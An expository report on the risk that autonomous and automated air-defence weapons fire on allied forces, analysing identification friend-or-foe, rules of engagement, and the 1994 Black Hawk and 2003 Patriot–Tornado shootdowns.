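# The risk that autonomous weapons will fire on allied forces in multinational operations

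## How forces tell friend from foe, and what makes a weapon autonomous

Fratricide, or friendly fire, is a mistaken attack on one's own or allied forces. An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action. The risk of fratricide by such weapons arises in air defence, where missile batteries have for decades used software that can carry an engagement from first radar contact to launch, and more recently with drones that select their own targets. When several countries fight together, these weapons may mistakenly hit an ally's aircraft or vehicles.

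It is unclear whether automation makes friendly fire more likely. Mechanical failure alone causes very few incidents. In almost all cases, somebody deliberately fired at a target that turned out to be friendly, according to the chapter *Avoiding Fratricide* in *Who Goes There* (1993), an Office of Technology Assessment study for the US Congress. Software does not panic and can instantly check a contact against a long list of friendly positions, but it treats a bad reading as correct unless its designers built in a check. The best-documented cases include the two US helicopters that US fighters shot down over northern Iraq in 1994, with no automation in the firing decision; the two aircraft that Patriot missile units destroyed in 2003; and the losses of 2024 and 2026.

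In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update its directive on autonomy in weapons within 90 days, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). A week later Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the secretary of defense that an update which cut safeguards would risk friendly fire on US and allied troops. He added that an adversary might manipulate hastily fielded systems to cause such an incident, so that a host country would withdraw basing or overflight rights.

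### How often it happens

The Gulf War of 1991 prompted the congressional study. Friendly fire caused 35 of the 148 US combat deaths in that war, or 24 percent, and 72 of the 467 nonfatal casualties, or 15 percent. Military writers had long put the usual share at about 2 percent. To find out whether the Gulf War was unusual, the Office of Technology Assessment examined the army's few detailed surveys of what had killed or wounded each soldier. Friendly fire caused 13 percent of the deaths in one battalion that fought on New Georgia and in Burma in 1943 and 1944. On Bougainville in 1944, it caused 15 percent of the deaths, and 24 percent of those in a smaller group whom doctors autopsied. The Vietnam data do not record who fired, but four types of weapon that were almost certainly in US or allied hands caused 11 percent of the casualties by themselves.

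The Office concluded from this that 15 to 20 percent may be normal. That goes somewhat beyond the evidence, since the Second World War surveys cover only a handful of units in jungle fighting. They do show that the 2 percent figure was far too low wherever anyone checked. The percentages are a poor guide to how often air defences shoot down friendly planes, because the surveys concern ground troops and none of the 35 Americans killed by friendly fire in the Gulf died in an aircraft.

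Friendly-fire incidents are hard to count because in most battles nobody knows who fired which shot. The exceptions tend to involve ammunition that happened to leave an identifiable trace. US warships in the Pacific carried some shells loaded with dye, a different colour for each ship, so that gunners could tell their own splashes apart. After a night battle off Guadalcanal, the crew of the cruiser *Atlanta* found nineteen hits marked with the green dye of another American cruiser. In the Gulf War only US tanks fired depleted uranium, which left a detectable trace on whatever it struck, so investigators found cases that would have gone unnoticed in earlier wars. Records are also poor because fratricide embarrasses people and can end careers. During the Vietnam War the US Army filed it under headings such as "misadventure".

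Even with a perfect count, the friendly-fire rate depends on what the deaths are divided by. The 35 deaths in the Gulf were 24 percent of US deaths, but they equal well under one percent of the 20,000 or more enemy soldiers killed. The share of US deaths rises as the enemy becomes less effective, and it reaches 100 percent if only the US side is shooting, so the 24 percent does not prove that US troops had become more careless. It also excludes allied deaths, such as those of the nine British soldiers killed when US A-10 aircraft fired Maverick missiles at their armoured vehicles. Those are the losses that matter most in a coalition.

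Definitions of friendly fire also differ, and the difference matters for autonomous weapons. The Office counted every case in which friendly personnel came under fire from weapons operated by other friendly personnel, except purely mechanical malfunctions. The US Army's training command counted only cases in which the shooter believed the target was the enemy. In February 1991 a US radar-seeking missile lost the Iraqi radar it was meant for, searched for it again, and locked onto an American radar, wounding two soldiers. Under the narrower definition this was an accident, because nobody believed the American radar was Iraqi. Yet it is the closest thing in the Gulf War list to an autonomous weapon selecting the wrong target. The wider definition, which covers mistaken attacks whether the error was a person's or a machine's, suits this subject better.

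Failures of coordination accounted for 45 percent of 58 direct-fire fratricide incidents in the Second World War, Korea and Vietnam, misidentification for 26 percent and inexperience for 19 percent, according to US Army figures. These shares do not show how much each remedy would achieve, because most incidents are chains of errors and breaking any link would have prevented the shot. *Avoiding Fratricide* describes a computer simulation of land combat in which fratricide disappeared if every unit knew exactly where its friends were, or if every shooter could identify targets perfectly. Each remedy might prevent 75 percent of cases on its own, but many would be the same cases, so the percentages cannot be added together.

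### From radar contact to launch

Combat identification is the process of deciding whether a detected object is friendly, hostile, neutral or unknown. It is part of a longer sequence, which is easiest to follow in a Patriot battery, a US Army ground unit that shoots down aircraft and ballistic missiles with its own missiles.

The battery's radar detects an object. Software joins successive radar returns into a track, a running record of the object's position, speed and assigned identity, and then classifies the track as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or something else. The next step is to identify whose it is, using radio replies, flight behaviour and the air picture, which is the set of tracks and identities that the unit sees from its own sensors and, over data links, from others. A person or a machine must then compare the result with the rules of engagement, the orders that govern when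 and on whose authority a unit may fire. The remaining steps are approval, launch and a last chance to abort while the battery's missile is in flight. A mistake at one step becomes an input to the next. A crew will ask different questions about a track labelled "missile" than about one labelled "aircraft", and in 2003 a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado that had been misclassified as a missile.

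Patriot can run in semi-automatic mode, where it fires only if a person approves, or in automatic mode, where it fires unless a person stops it. The table also includes an autonomous weapon that nobody supervises after activation. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes the two Patriot modes step by step. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, first worked with the system in the late 1970s.

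| Step | Semi-automatic mode | Automatic mode | Autonomous, without a supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect and form a track | Machine | Machine | Machine |
| Classify | Machine; the crew can question the result | Machine; the crew can question the result if there is time | Machine |
| Identify | Machine proposes an identity; the crew adds outside information | The same, usually in less time | Machine, from its sensors and the data that people loaded beforehand |
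| Check the rules of engagement | Crew | People choose settings in advance; the crew watches for exceptions | People set limits before activation |
| Authorise | A person must approve | No approval needed; a person can halt the engagement | Activation takes the place of approval |
| Fire | Machine launches and guides the missile | Machine launches and guides the missile | Machine |
| Abort | A person can abort in flight | A person can abort in flight | Only the weapon's own stopping rules, unless a radio link remains |

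The first rows of the table hardly differ because a machine produces the track and its first label in all three arrangements. A person who approves a shot in semi-automatic mode may therefore be approving a conclusion that the software reached. If the crew does nothing, the system holds fire in semi-automatic mode but fires in automatic mode. Automatic mode exists because some threats leave no time to wait for approval. Hawley considers ballistic missile engagements too complex and too short for a person to take part in each step.

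Writers often call the semi-automatic arrangement "human in the loop" and the automatic one "human on the loop". The Pentagon's 2023 directive, as quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets after activation without further intervention by an operator. The definition expressly includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override, so it covers Patriot in automatic mode, even though a crew sits at the console. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". US policy does not require a person in the loop, and Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, calls that supposed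 requirement a myth.

The Pentagon defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one that engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. The word "group" is open to interpretation. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the hypothetical example of a brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a particular formation of enemy tanks, which scatters before the drones arrive. If the drones then search the area for single tanks, it is unclear whether a person has still selected the targets. In a coalition, some of the tanks they find could belong to an ally.

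A weapon's level of automation also depends on how a force chooses to use it. Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as able to carry out a whole mission while an operator only watches, but in a 2023 interview that Just Security cites, the company's chief executive described an operator making the final decision on each target. The same weapon can be autonomous in one army and semi-autonomous in another, and a single army can use it both ways at different times.

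The word "autonomous" can also mislead, because reports on the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 use it for a battery that has lost contact with its higher headquarters or works apart from it. In this sense, the word describes command and communications. A person can still approve every shot such a battery fires, and a battery in full contact with headquarters can be in automatic mode.

### What a reply proves

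An identification friend or foe (IFF) system sends a radio signal to an aircraft or ship and identifies it as friendly if its transponder replies correctly. Engineers call this cooperative identification because it works only if the target replies.

Encryption protects both the question and the answer. Without it, an enemy could forge the answer and fly its aircraft through the defences as friends, or forge the question and make friendly aircraft reveal their identity and position. Even with a good cipher, an enemy could record a valid question and send it again later, so forces change the keys often and must get new ones to every unit in the field. *Avoiding Fratricide* notes that this burden stifled IFF training in some US Army air defence units in Europe. Newer allied identification systems, Mode 5 for the radio question and Link 16 for sharing positions, also depend on secret keys.

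A correct reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but silence can come from an enemy, a neutral, or a friend whose transponder is broken, switched off or loaded with the wrong key. How much silence should worry a crew depends on what share of the aircraft in the sky are friendly. Suppose, for illustration, that 99 of 100 aircraft are friendly and that one friendly transponder in twenty fails to answer. About five friends will be silent, along with the one enemy, so a silent aircraft is about five times as likely to be a friend as an enemy. If 50 of the 100 were enemies, two or three friends would be silent along with the 50 enemies, and a silent aircraft would very probably be an enemy. A coalition that controls the air is closer to the first situation, in which a force that treats silence as hostile will mostly hit its own side.

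Non-cooperative identification needs no reply from the object being identified. It uses the object's shape, flight path, emissions or image, and unlike IFF it can give positive evidence that the object is hostile. This was fairly simple during the Cold War, because NATO and the Warsaw Pact used different weapons. By 1991 it was no longer simple, because Syria, fighting on the US side, had the same Soviet tanks as Iraq, and Iraq had the same French-made aircraft as France. A force can still look for finer differences, such as engines, radar frequencies or the weapons under a wing, but it needs a library of signatures covering each type from every angle and with each load. It must also keep the library secret, since an enemy who learned which features mattered could alter them.

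How reliable an identification device must be depends on whether it adds to human judgment or replaces it. People already prevent most potential fratricide by using their eyes and common sense. *Avoiding Fratricide* estimates that a device that is right 90 percent of the time is adequate as an additional check but would be disastrous as a replacement for human judgment. A target-recognition program that is useful as an extra check can therefore be dangerous in a weapon that relies on it alone.

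### Two ways to be wrong

A shooter can mistake a friend for an enemy or an enemy for a friend. Without more information, reducing one error usually increases the other, and rules of engagement determine which error a force would rather make.

Let *p* be the probability that the target is hostile, *F* the harm from shooting a friend and *E* the harm from sparing an enemy. The expected harm is *pE* from holding fire and (1 − *p*)*F* from firing, so firing does less expected harm when *p* is greater than *F*/(*F* + *E*). If sparing an enemy would do nine times as much harm as shooting a friend, a shooter should fire at anything with more than a 10 percent chance of being hostile. If shooting a friend would do nine times as much harm as sparing an enemy, the threshold is 90 percent.

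Real rules follow this pattern. An aircraft carrier is a single, very valuable target that one attacker can disable, so in wartime the US Navy assumes that an approaching aircraft is hostile until it proves otherwise. Fighters defending a wide area with further layers of defence behind them can let an unknown aircraft pass, so they assume that it may be friendly until they have positive evidence that it is an enemy. The carrier's defenders therefore need a dependable way to recognise friends, which IFF supplies, while the area defenders gain little from IFF and need non-cooperative methods that can recognise enemies.

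Human shooters lower their threshold as they feel more danger, so they need less evidence to fire. Gunners in exercises who have just come under attack are much more likely to judge the next aircraft hostile. In US tank exercises, fratricide became rarer as the range shortened, since targets were easier to recognise, but rose sharply at the very shortest ranges, where crews faced the most immediate danger. A machine has a real advantage here because its threshold stays where somebody set it. But that person has to set it in advance, for a battle that may look quite different from the one they expected, and the formula is only as good as the estimate of *p*.

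Safeguards against friendly fire can also be too strict. As they tighten, losses to friendly fire fall but losses to the enemy rise, so total losses are lowest somewhere in between. After the Gulf War, some people alleged that strict identification rules had let an Iraqi fighter escape and then shoot down a US Navy jet. The Pentagon was not certain but thought a surface-to-air missile had hit the jet. The case shows how hard it is to identify deaths caused by caution, since they look like ordinary losses to the enemy.

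### What allies add

IFF is of little use until nearly every aircraft, ship or vehicle in the area has compatible equipment, which is hardest to arrange in a coalition. The United States can give an ally its encryption keys for one operation and change them afterwards, but it cannot take back what the ally has learned from the equipment, and that knowledge would let another country run a secure system with its own keys. *Avoiding Fratricide* identified two ways around this: a simplified system that temporary partners could use, or a division of territory that made each ally responsible for its own area, with special procedures along the boundaries. Non-cooperative identification has a similar problem, because a force needs the radar signature of an ally's aircraft to recognise it, and the ally may not want to share that signature.

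Cues that work for one army can mislead a coalition. Radio traffic in a foreign language is a sign of the enemy only if all friendly forces speak the same language. In August 1944, US Army units in France marked their positions with yellow smoke while the Royal Air Force was using yellow smoke to mark its targets, so the troops drew more bombs as they burned more smoke.

Rules of engagement and chains of command also differ. If one ally assumes that unknown aircraft are hostile and its neighbour assumes that they may be friendly, an aircraft that does not identify itself may be shot down in the first ally's zone but not in the second's, and its pilot may not know where the boundary is. The Office of Technology Assessment found that fratricide between neighbouring units seemed to become more likely the further apart they were in the chain of command. Units from two countries may have no common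 superior below the commander of the whole operation, so a warning may have to go up one country's chain of command and down the other's, while the engagement takes only seconds.

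## The 1994 shootdown of two US helicopters over northern Iraq

On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq. The weather was clear, and both fighter pilots had flown past the helicopters to look at them. All 26 people aboard died: 15 Americans and 11 others, including British, French and Turkish officers and Kurdish representatives. People made every decision in the engagement, so the case is a useful comparison for shootdowns in which software handled part of the engagement.

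The fighters and the helicopters belonged to Operation Provide Comfort, in which the United States and 12 other countries had protected Kurds in northern Iraq since 1991. Coalition fighters kept Iraqi aircraft out of a no-fly zone north of the 36th parallel. An AWACS, a converted airliner with a large radar and a crew of controllers, directed coalition aircraft from an orbit over Turkey. Army helicopters carried people and supplies to the coalition's outpost at Zakhu, just inside Iraq, and to Kurdish towns. That morning, the two helicopters were taking the outpost's outgoing commander and his successor to meet Kurdish leaders.

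### Seven minutes

The helicopters entered the zone about an hour before the F-15s and landed at Zakhu. Their crews told the AWACS crew when they took off again for Irbil, a town deep inside the zone. The F-15s were to search the zone for hostile aircraft before the rest of the day's flights arrived. Two minutes after the F-15s entered, the lead pilot's radar picked up a low, slow contact. His first IFF query, in the unencrypted Mode 1, got no reply. He reported the contact to the AWACS, where a controller answered "clean there", meaning that his screen showed nothing at that spot. A query in Mode 4, the encrypted system, got a friendly reply for about a second and then nothing. When the pilot reported the contact again, the controller answered "hits there" but did not add that the hits might be friendly.

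The lead pilot then flew past the helicopters and identified them as Hinds, Soviet-designed helicopters that Iraq used. He asked his wingman to confirm, and the wingman made his own pass and radioed "Tally two". The lead pilot told the AWACS that he was engaging, made a last Mode 1 check and fired. According to the National Interest's *Tragedy*, he hit the trailing helicopter with an AIM-120 missile from about four miles, and the wingman hit the other with an AIM-9 from about 9,000 feet. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reconstructs the sequence in *Engineering a Safer World*. Seven minutes passed between the first radar contact and the shootdown.

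An Air Force accident board investigated for six weeks and heard 137 witnesses. Congress later asked its audit office, the General Accounting Office (GAO), to review the military's investigations. GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997) broadly supports the board's account of the causes but corrects it on the identification friend or foe (IFF) evidence and on who could have stopped the engagement.

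### What the transponders answered

The helicopters were transmitting the wrong Mode 1 code. Coalition aircraft used code 42 outside the zone and 52 inside it, and the helicopter crews had kept 42 after crossing the border. Other Black Hawk pilots told GAO that they routinely did this and nobody had ever corrected them. The president of the accident board concluded that the wrong code explained why the F-15s received no Mode 1 reply. An Air Force task force later showed that he was mistaken. The lead pilot's equipment should have displayed any Mode 1 or Mode 2 reply, whatever the code, at the settings he described for some of his attempts. The AWACS was receiving both kinds of reply from the helicopters at the time.

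Mode 2 gives each aircraft its own code, and the helicopters had theirs set correctly. The operation's standing orders required pilots to rely mainly on Modes 2 and 4, but the lead pilot had told his wingman before take-off that they would use Modes 1 and 4. Following the orders might not have helped, since no Mode 2 reply appeared on the lead pilot's display even when the settings should have allowed one.

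Nobody has explained the Mode 4 failure either. The lead pilot tried twice more and the wingman tried once, but neither got a reply. The board president said the pilots might have selected the wrong mode, their equipment might have misread the replies, or the helicopter crews might have loaded the wrong code. Other possible causes on the president's list were that the two helicopters, flying close together, had garbled each other's replies, or that mountains had blocked the signal. The US Army's commander in Europe objected that there was no evidence the crews had loaded the wrong code. In tests a few days later, the wingman's set could not display Mode 4 signals from the test equipment, but a laboratory then took it apart and found no fault.

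The one-second reply was the lead pilot's best evidence that the helicopters were friendly, because a correct encrypted reply is hard to produce by accident. On the day of the shootdown, he reported that his first Mode 4 check had been positive. Nine days later, under investigation, he told the board that the reply had lasted only a second and attributed it to an equipment anomaly.

### A schedule that left out the helicopters

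The F-15 pilots believed that the zone held no friendly aircraft. The Air Tasking Order, the daily schedule for all coalition flights, listed "as required" instead of flight times for the helicopters because their missions changed daily. Standing orders also barred coalition aircraft from the zone until fighters had searched it. The Army's helicopters were officially exempt because they flew to Zakhu so often, but nobody had told the F-15 pilots.

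The F-16 pilots at the same base did have the helicopters' schedule. Leveson, Allen and Storey report in *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model* that the head of their squadron had made a special effort to get it, because F-16s sometimes flew low enough to meet helicopters. The commander of the whole operation flew with that squadron, saw the schedule at its briefings, and assumed that every squadron received it.

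The helicopter crews could not hear the F-15 pilots discussing them, because they were on a different radio frequency. Even on the same frequency, they could not have communicated unless the F-15 pilots turned off their radios' anti-jamming mode, which was incompatible with the helicopters' radios. The F-15 pilots had a list of aircraft types that required this, but the Black Hawk was not on it. Six months earlier, helicopter pilots had complained that fighters kept locking their radars onto them and had asked for a way to talk to the fighter pilots. They got suitable radios only after the shootdown.

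### Why the AWACS crew stayed silent

The AWACS crew knew that the helicopters had left Zakhu and were flying east into the zone. The controller for aircraft travelling to and from the zone had kept the helicopters instead of handing them over to the controller for aircraft inside it. He did not know that "Lima", the code name the helicopter crew gave for their destination, meant Irbil, and he thought the helicopters were still near the border.

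When the helicopters flew in among mountains, their radar and IFF returns faded. The AWACS computer kept moving their track at its last known speed and heading, but without the letter H that marked it as a helicopter. The surveillance officer placed an arrow on the senior director's screen to point out the helicopters' last known position. The director, who supervised the controllers, did not respond, and the arrow disappeared automatically after 60 seconds. Shortly after the F-15s entered the zone, the first controller deleted the track.

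At his court martial, the senior director said the crew had assumed the helicopters had landed. He also said the crew shared its air picture with commanders on the ground over a data link and did not want to send them an inaccurate one. Deleting the helicopters' uncertain position from that picture removed the only sign that friendly helicopters were in the zone.

The helicopters' IFF replies reappeared on the AWACS screens about seven minutes before the shootdown, at first intermittently and then continuously for two minutes. In the final two minutes, the fighters and helicopters were too close together for the crew to tell them apart. For several minutes, then, the controllers' screens showed friendly replies near the position the F-15s had reported, but no evidence suggests that anyone connected the two. The surveillance staff thought they were responsible only for the area south of the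 zone, while the controllers thought the surveillance staff identified unknown aircraft everywhere.

It was the crew's first day working together. They had completed only one of the two required simulator sessions, and the mission crew commander, who had flown once in three months, was not currently qualified. Two experienced instructors were aboard to help, but one was taking a break in the galley and the other had gone to the rest area to read and sleep.

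An officer known as the airborne command element also flew in the AWACS as the air commander's representative. The board's report quoted testimony that he had no decision-making authority, but GAO found that he could have stopped the engagement. GAO also found that the F-15 pilots were required to report any intercept of an unidentified aircraft to him. The pilots did not contact him about the helicopters. He overheard the radio calls, suspected an Iraqi trap and was still working out a plan when the pilots fired. He testified that he had no idea they would act so quickly.

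### The visual pass

The rules of engagement required the pilots to identify the target by eye. The lead pilot flew past at more than 500 miles an hour, about 1,000 feet to the side of the helicopters and 300 feet above them. He was worried about ground fire and about hitting the mountains, and he told GAO that he looked at the helicopters for "between 3 and 4 seconds". During that time he was also making a radio call and pulling out a guide to helicopter silhouettes. The wingman looked for two or three seconds from further away.

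To test whether others could have done better, the board had other pilots fly the same kind of pass in F-15s. They could not identify the Black Hawks or see any of the six American flags on each one. The helicopters also carried extra fuel tanks on stubby wings, which made them look more like armed Hinds. The pilots who shot them down had learned to recognise Black Hawks from pictures the Army had taken from the ground, none of which showed these tanks.

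Even if the helicopters had been Hinds, they would not necessarily have been Iraqi, because Syria and Turkey also flew them, and Turkey belonged to the coalition. The lead pilot told GAO that he had seen no Iraqi flag and no hostile behaviour, and had assumed the helicopters were Iraqi because they were in the middle of Iraq. But an officer who ran weekly meetings for the squadrons testified that he had repeatedly warned them that any helicopter on their radar was probably American, Turkish or from the United Nations.

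The wingman never identified the helicopters as Hinds. He later explained that "Tally two" meant only that he could see two helicopters, but the lead pilot took it as confirmation that they were Hinds. Fighter pilots keep radio calls short to avoid distracting one another, which discouraged the lead pilot from asking what his wingman meant.

### Individual error and practical drift

An Air Force task force attributed the shootdown to individual failures by the AWACS crew, who did not provide an accurate air picture, and the pilots, who misidentified the target. The pilots' haste is the best evidence for this explanation. The helicopters were slow, threatened nobody and were flying away from the area where the Kurds lived under coalition protection. The wingman said in hindsight, "We should have taken another pass". The officer directing the day's mission from the ground told GAO that the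 fighters could have returned to Turkey, refuelled and still caught the helicopters before they left the zone.

The operation's commander suggested that the F-15 pilots rushed because they would have lost their chance at a shootdown if they had consulted superiors. F-16s, whose pilots had made the operation's only previous fighter shootdown, were due in the zone 10 to 15 minutes later. This is one officer's opinion, and he had received a letter of admonition over the incident.

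In his book *Friendly Fire*, Scott Snook, a US Army officer with a doctorate in organisational behaviour and a survivor of friendly fire, instead attributes the shootdown to "practical drift", the slow separation of daily practice from written procedure. Each unit adapts the common rules to its own work, usually for sensible reasons, and the differences do no harm until the units have to rely on each other. Snook thinks the people involved behaved much as theory would predict.

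Much of the evidence fits the idea that practice had drifted away from procedure. AWACS crews had stopped handing helicopters over between controllers because the helicopters rarely went far past the border, so two handovers per flight seemed wasteful. Helicopter crews had become used to keeping one Mode 1 code. After a reorganisation in 1991, nobody took over the job of coordinating Army and Air Force flights, and the helicopter unit had sent no one to the weekly scheduling meeting for three or four months. Snook attributes the missing handover to a broken console that forced two controllers to sit apart, but Leveson and colleagues point out that crews usually skipped the handover even when the two sat side by side, which, if true, strengthens the case for drift.

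Drift accounts for the missing information, but haste is a more convincing explanation for the pilots' failure to seek it by reporting to the command officer. About a week before the shootdown, F-15 pilots had prepared to attack an Iraqi aircraft that they believed was inside the zone. The officer on duty as airborne command element judged that it was outside and might be bait. The pilots ignored several calls to stop, and turned back only after he ordered them to return to their patrol point or to base. The director of operations then told the F-15 representative that the command officer's word was final. GAO could not establish that the wingman, who commanded the squadron, was at that meeting, but officials said that the whole fighter community knew of the incident.

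The shootdown is strong evidence that human approval alone does not prevent fratricide, even when the shooter has time and can see the target. The pilots' visual identification was supposed to be an independent check, but the missing IFF replies and a schedule with no friendly flights had already led them to expect an enemy. The case does not show that a machine would have held fire. Software would have had the same schedule and the same missing replies, although a fixed rule against firing after any valid Mode 4 reply, however brief, might have saved the helicopters. A single disaster also cannot show how often human judgment prevents one. In the incident a week earlier, an officer did stop an attack, but that officer was outside the cockpit, with a different view of the situation and the authority to refuse.

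### Punishments and changes

Two Air Force commands investigated 14 officers. Only the AWACS senior director faced a court martial, which acquitted him. The wingman was charged with negligent homicide, but a military judge recommended dropping the case. The judge thought the lead pilot had probably announced the engagement before the wingman answered, which relieved the wingman of the duty to identify the helicopters himself. Both pilots received letters of reprimand. In August 1995, days after a congressional hearing, the Air Force's chief of staff disqualified them from flying duties for three years and barred three of the AWACS officers from controlling aircraft for at least three years. GAO found no evidence that senior leaders had improperly influenced these proceedings, but the Pentagon did not let it interview the officers who ran them.

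Commanders began to change procedures the day after the shootdown. They put the helicopters' flight times in the Air Tasking Order and fitted radios that could reach the fighters. Either measure could have stopped the sequence of errors before the visual pass. They also required spoken confirmation that each aircraft's Mode 4 was working before it entered the zone. That check would detect a dead transponder or a wrong code, but not a signal blocked by a mountain. White stripes on the rotor blades made the helicopters easier to recognise from above if a pilot looked long enough.

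The Air Force recertified every AWACS crew by October 1994 and increased the number of crews from 28 to 40 by August 1996. It also assigned an F-15 pilot to the operation's staff, something the commander had requested several times before the shootdown without success.

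## The Patriot battery that shot down a British Tornado in March 2003

In March 2003, early in the US-led invasion of Iraq, a US Army Patriot crew in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado bomber returning to base, killing the pilot and navigator instantly. Patriot's software had labelled the aircraft an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar emissions and so threatens air defence batteries. The crew fired at a symbol on a screen, whereas the F-15 pilots who shot down two Black Hawks in 1994 had flown past the helicopters and looked at them first.

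The Royal Air Force (RAF) held a Board of Inquiry in parallel with US Army investigations. The two sides shared information, and the RAF board had the wreckage, the aircraft's data recorder and statements from British and American witnesses. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the board's findings and lists eight contributory factors, five of which concern the Patriot battery.

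### About a minute to decide

The Tornado, serial number ZG710, was the second of a pair in a larger group of coalition aircraft. Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams had attacked targets in south-west Baghdad and were 16 miles from their base, according to BBC News' *RAF Iraq deaths were 'avoidable'* (2006). Ground crew had checked the aircraft's IFF before engine start. On the way back into Kuwaiti airspace, the two men did their own checks and noted that the IFF switches were set correctly.

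At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March (still 22 March in London), the pilot had just begun to descend towards Ali Al Salem air base. The Tornado was at 17,938 feet when the missile struck. *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, a master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (McCarthy, 2013), calls the manoeuvre a combat landing, in which a pilot stays high until close to the base and then dives towards the runway.

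The Patriot battery stood near Camp Doha, where it protected ground troops from Iraqi ballistic missiles. FlightGlobal (2004) reported that the battery had engaged one the day before and that its newly trained operators were watching up to 50 tracks. According to MIT Technology Review, Patriot shows the crew its computers' conclusions as icons. The Tornado appeared as the icon for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The crew sent an IFF query and got no answer, so the track now met every condition for that classification. They launched in self-defence when the Tornado was about 25 kilometres away.

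The board estimated that the crew had about one minute to decide. The Cove, an Australian Army website, reports that three minutes passed between the aircraft's classification and its destruction, which would have given the crew longer, but it cites no source. According to the ministry, the crew launched the missile, so people made the final decision, but they relied on the software's classification of the track.

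### One silence counted twice

The icon and the unanswered IFF query were largely the same piece of evidence. Patriot recognised hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, one of which was the lack of an IFF reply. The board concluded that an encrypted Mode 4 reply would have prevented the classification altogether. Any track with this label had therefore already failed to reply, whether it was a missile or a friendly aircraft with a dead transponder, so the crew could learn almost nothing from the unanswered query.

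Suppose, for illustration, that one friendly flight in 100 descends in a way that fits the missile profile, that one friendly transponder in 20 fails to answer, and that the two are unrelated. The software will then mislabel one friendly flight in 2,000. A crew who mistakenly treat the transponder's silence as fresh evidence will divide by 20 again and put the chance at one in 40,000. Over 40,000 flights, they would expect one mislabelled friend but see about 20.

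According to The Cove, the battery queried the track again before firing. A second query can catch a momentary fault, such as a garbled reply or a mountain blocking the signal, but not a transponder that has lost power. To discover that the label was wrong, the crew needed information that did not depend on the Tornado's transponder, such as another unit's view of the aircraft or a longer look at its flight path.

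### Criteria drawn from missiles worldwide

The Patriot computer's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered the many types available around the world. The Tornado, ZG710, met them when it started its descent. The board thought the criteria "should have been much tauter" and based on the known threat from Iraq. A senior RAF source told FlightGlobal that many coalition aircraft could have met the criteria.

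Broad criteria are useful because the US Army sends Patriot units to many regions, and a battery whose software recognises only the expected missiles may miss an unexpected one. McCarthy therefore warns against making the criteria too narrow as well as too broad. But the Army did not have to use the same criteria in every war. Battalion headquarters could have sent narrower values to the crew by voice link, and the crew could have typed them in by hand.

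The danger was also known before the war. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who writes on autonomous weapons, found that operational tests had shown that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but that nobody had corrected the problem or covered it in operator training. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, quotes this finding as evidence that the causes lay in how the Army bought and developed the system. On this view, by the time soldiers can report a flaw, the design is too expensive to change. That may explain why the software stayed as it was, but not why training left out the risk, since the Army could have added it without changing the software.

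The rules for firing also depended on the label. Air Force controllers normally authorised Patriot engagements, but a battery could fire on its own authority at an anti-radiation missile, and Hawley describes the Tornado shot as a permissible act of self-defence. The Cove says the battery was under "weapons tight", an order to fire only at targets it had identified as hostile, but the label counted as identification. A classification error by the software therefore removed the need for outside approval when a second opinion would have been most useful. The board found that the rules of engagement were not robust enough to stop a crew from firing at a friendly aircraft that the system had misclassified.

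### Training to fire early

The Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The board called this crew fully trained, but their lessons had focused on generic threats and neglected the specific threats from Iraq and how to recognise false alarms. At the inquest in October 2006, the coroner, Andrew Walker, said the crew had been inadequately trained. Both judgments can be true, because the crew had completed a course that did not cover the problem they met.

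If the crew had waited, the Tornado's flight path would have changed as it approached the base, and the board thought that Patriot would probably have reclassified it. *Machine Failing* doubts that even experienced operators could have done much better, because they would have had so little time and information with which to overrule the system. The crew needed little information to wait, but they had no clear reason to do so. They had not been trained to recognise a false alarm, and nothing on their screens suggested that this was one. If the track had been a real anti-radiation missile, a delay could have allowed it to destroy their radar and perhaps kill them.

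### A battery without its communications equipment

The board listed the battery's "autonomous" operation, meaning its isolation from headquarters, as a factor. The battery's communications suite was still on the way from the United States, so the crew had to relay voice messages to battalion headquarters through a neighbouring battery. McCarthy considers this too slow for checking a track within a minute.

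Without a data link, the crew saw only what their own radar and IFF equipment detected. The board thought a wider air picture would have made them more likely to recognise ZG710 as a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF. The Cove reports that the other Tornado's IFF was working, so a crew who knew that the two were flying as a pair could have guessed that ZG710 was friendly too.

The missing data link probably also explains why the battery had no codes loaded for Mode 1, which all coalition aircraft used in Iraq. Headquarters normally sends such settings over the link, so without it the crew would have had to get the codes some other way and enter them by hand. The board concluded that the missing codes made the accident more likely, and McCarthy argues that Mode 1 would have provided a double check on Mode 4. But a power failure in the Tornado's transponder could have disabled both modes,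 so Mode 1 would have helped only if the fault was confined to the encrypted part of the equipment.

According to McCarthy, commanders let the battery operate without the equipment so that it could protect nearby troops. That was a reasonable choice for defence against ballistic missiles, which a battery can track with its own radar. But telling a friendly aircraft from a hostile object depends much more on information from others, and the commanders left the crew's authority to fire in self-defence unchanged. McCarthy recommends that armies set minimum conditions for a battery operating alone, such as having every IFF mode working.

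### A fault that nobody noticed

The board concluded that ZG710's IFF had a fault the crew did not know about. It ruled out external damage and the possibility that the navigator had switched the system off. The most likely cause was a failed power supply, since investigators found that certain power failures did not trigger a cockpit warning.

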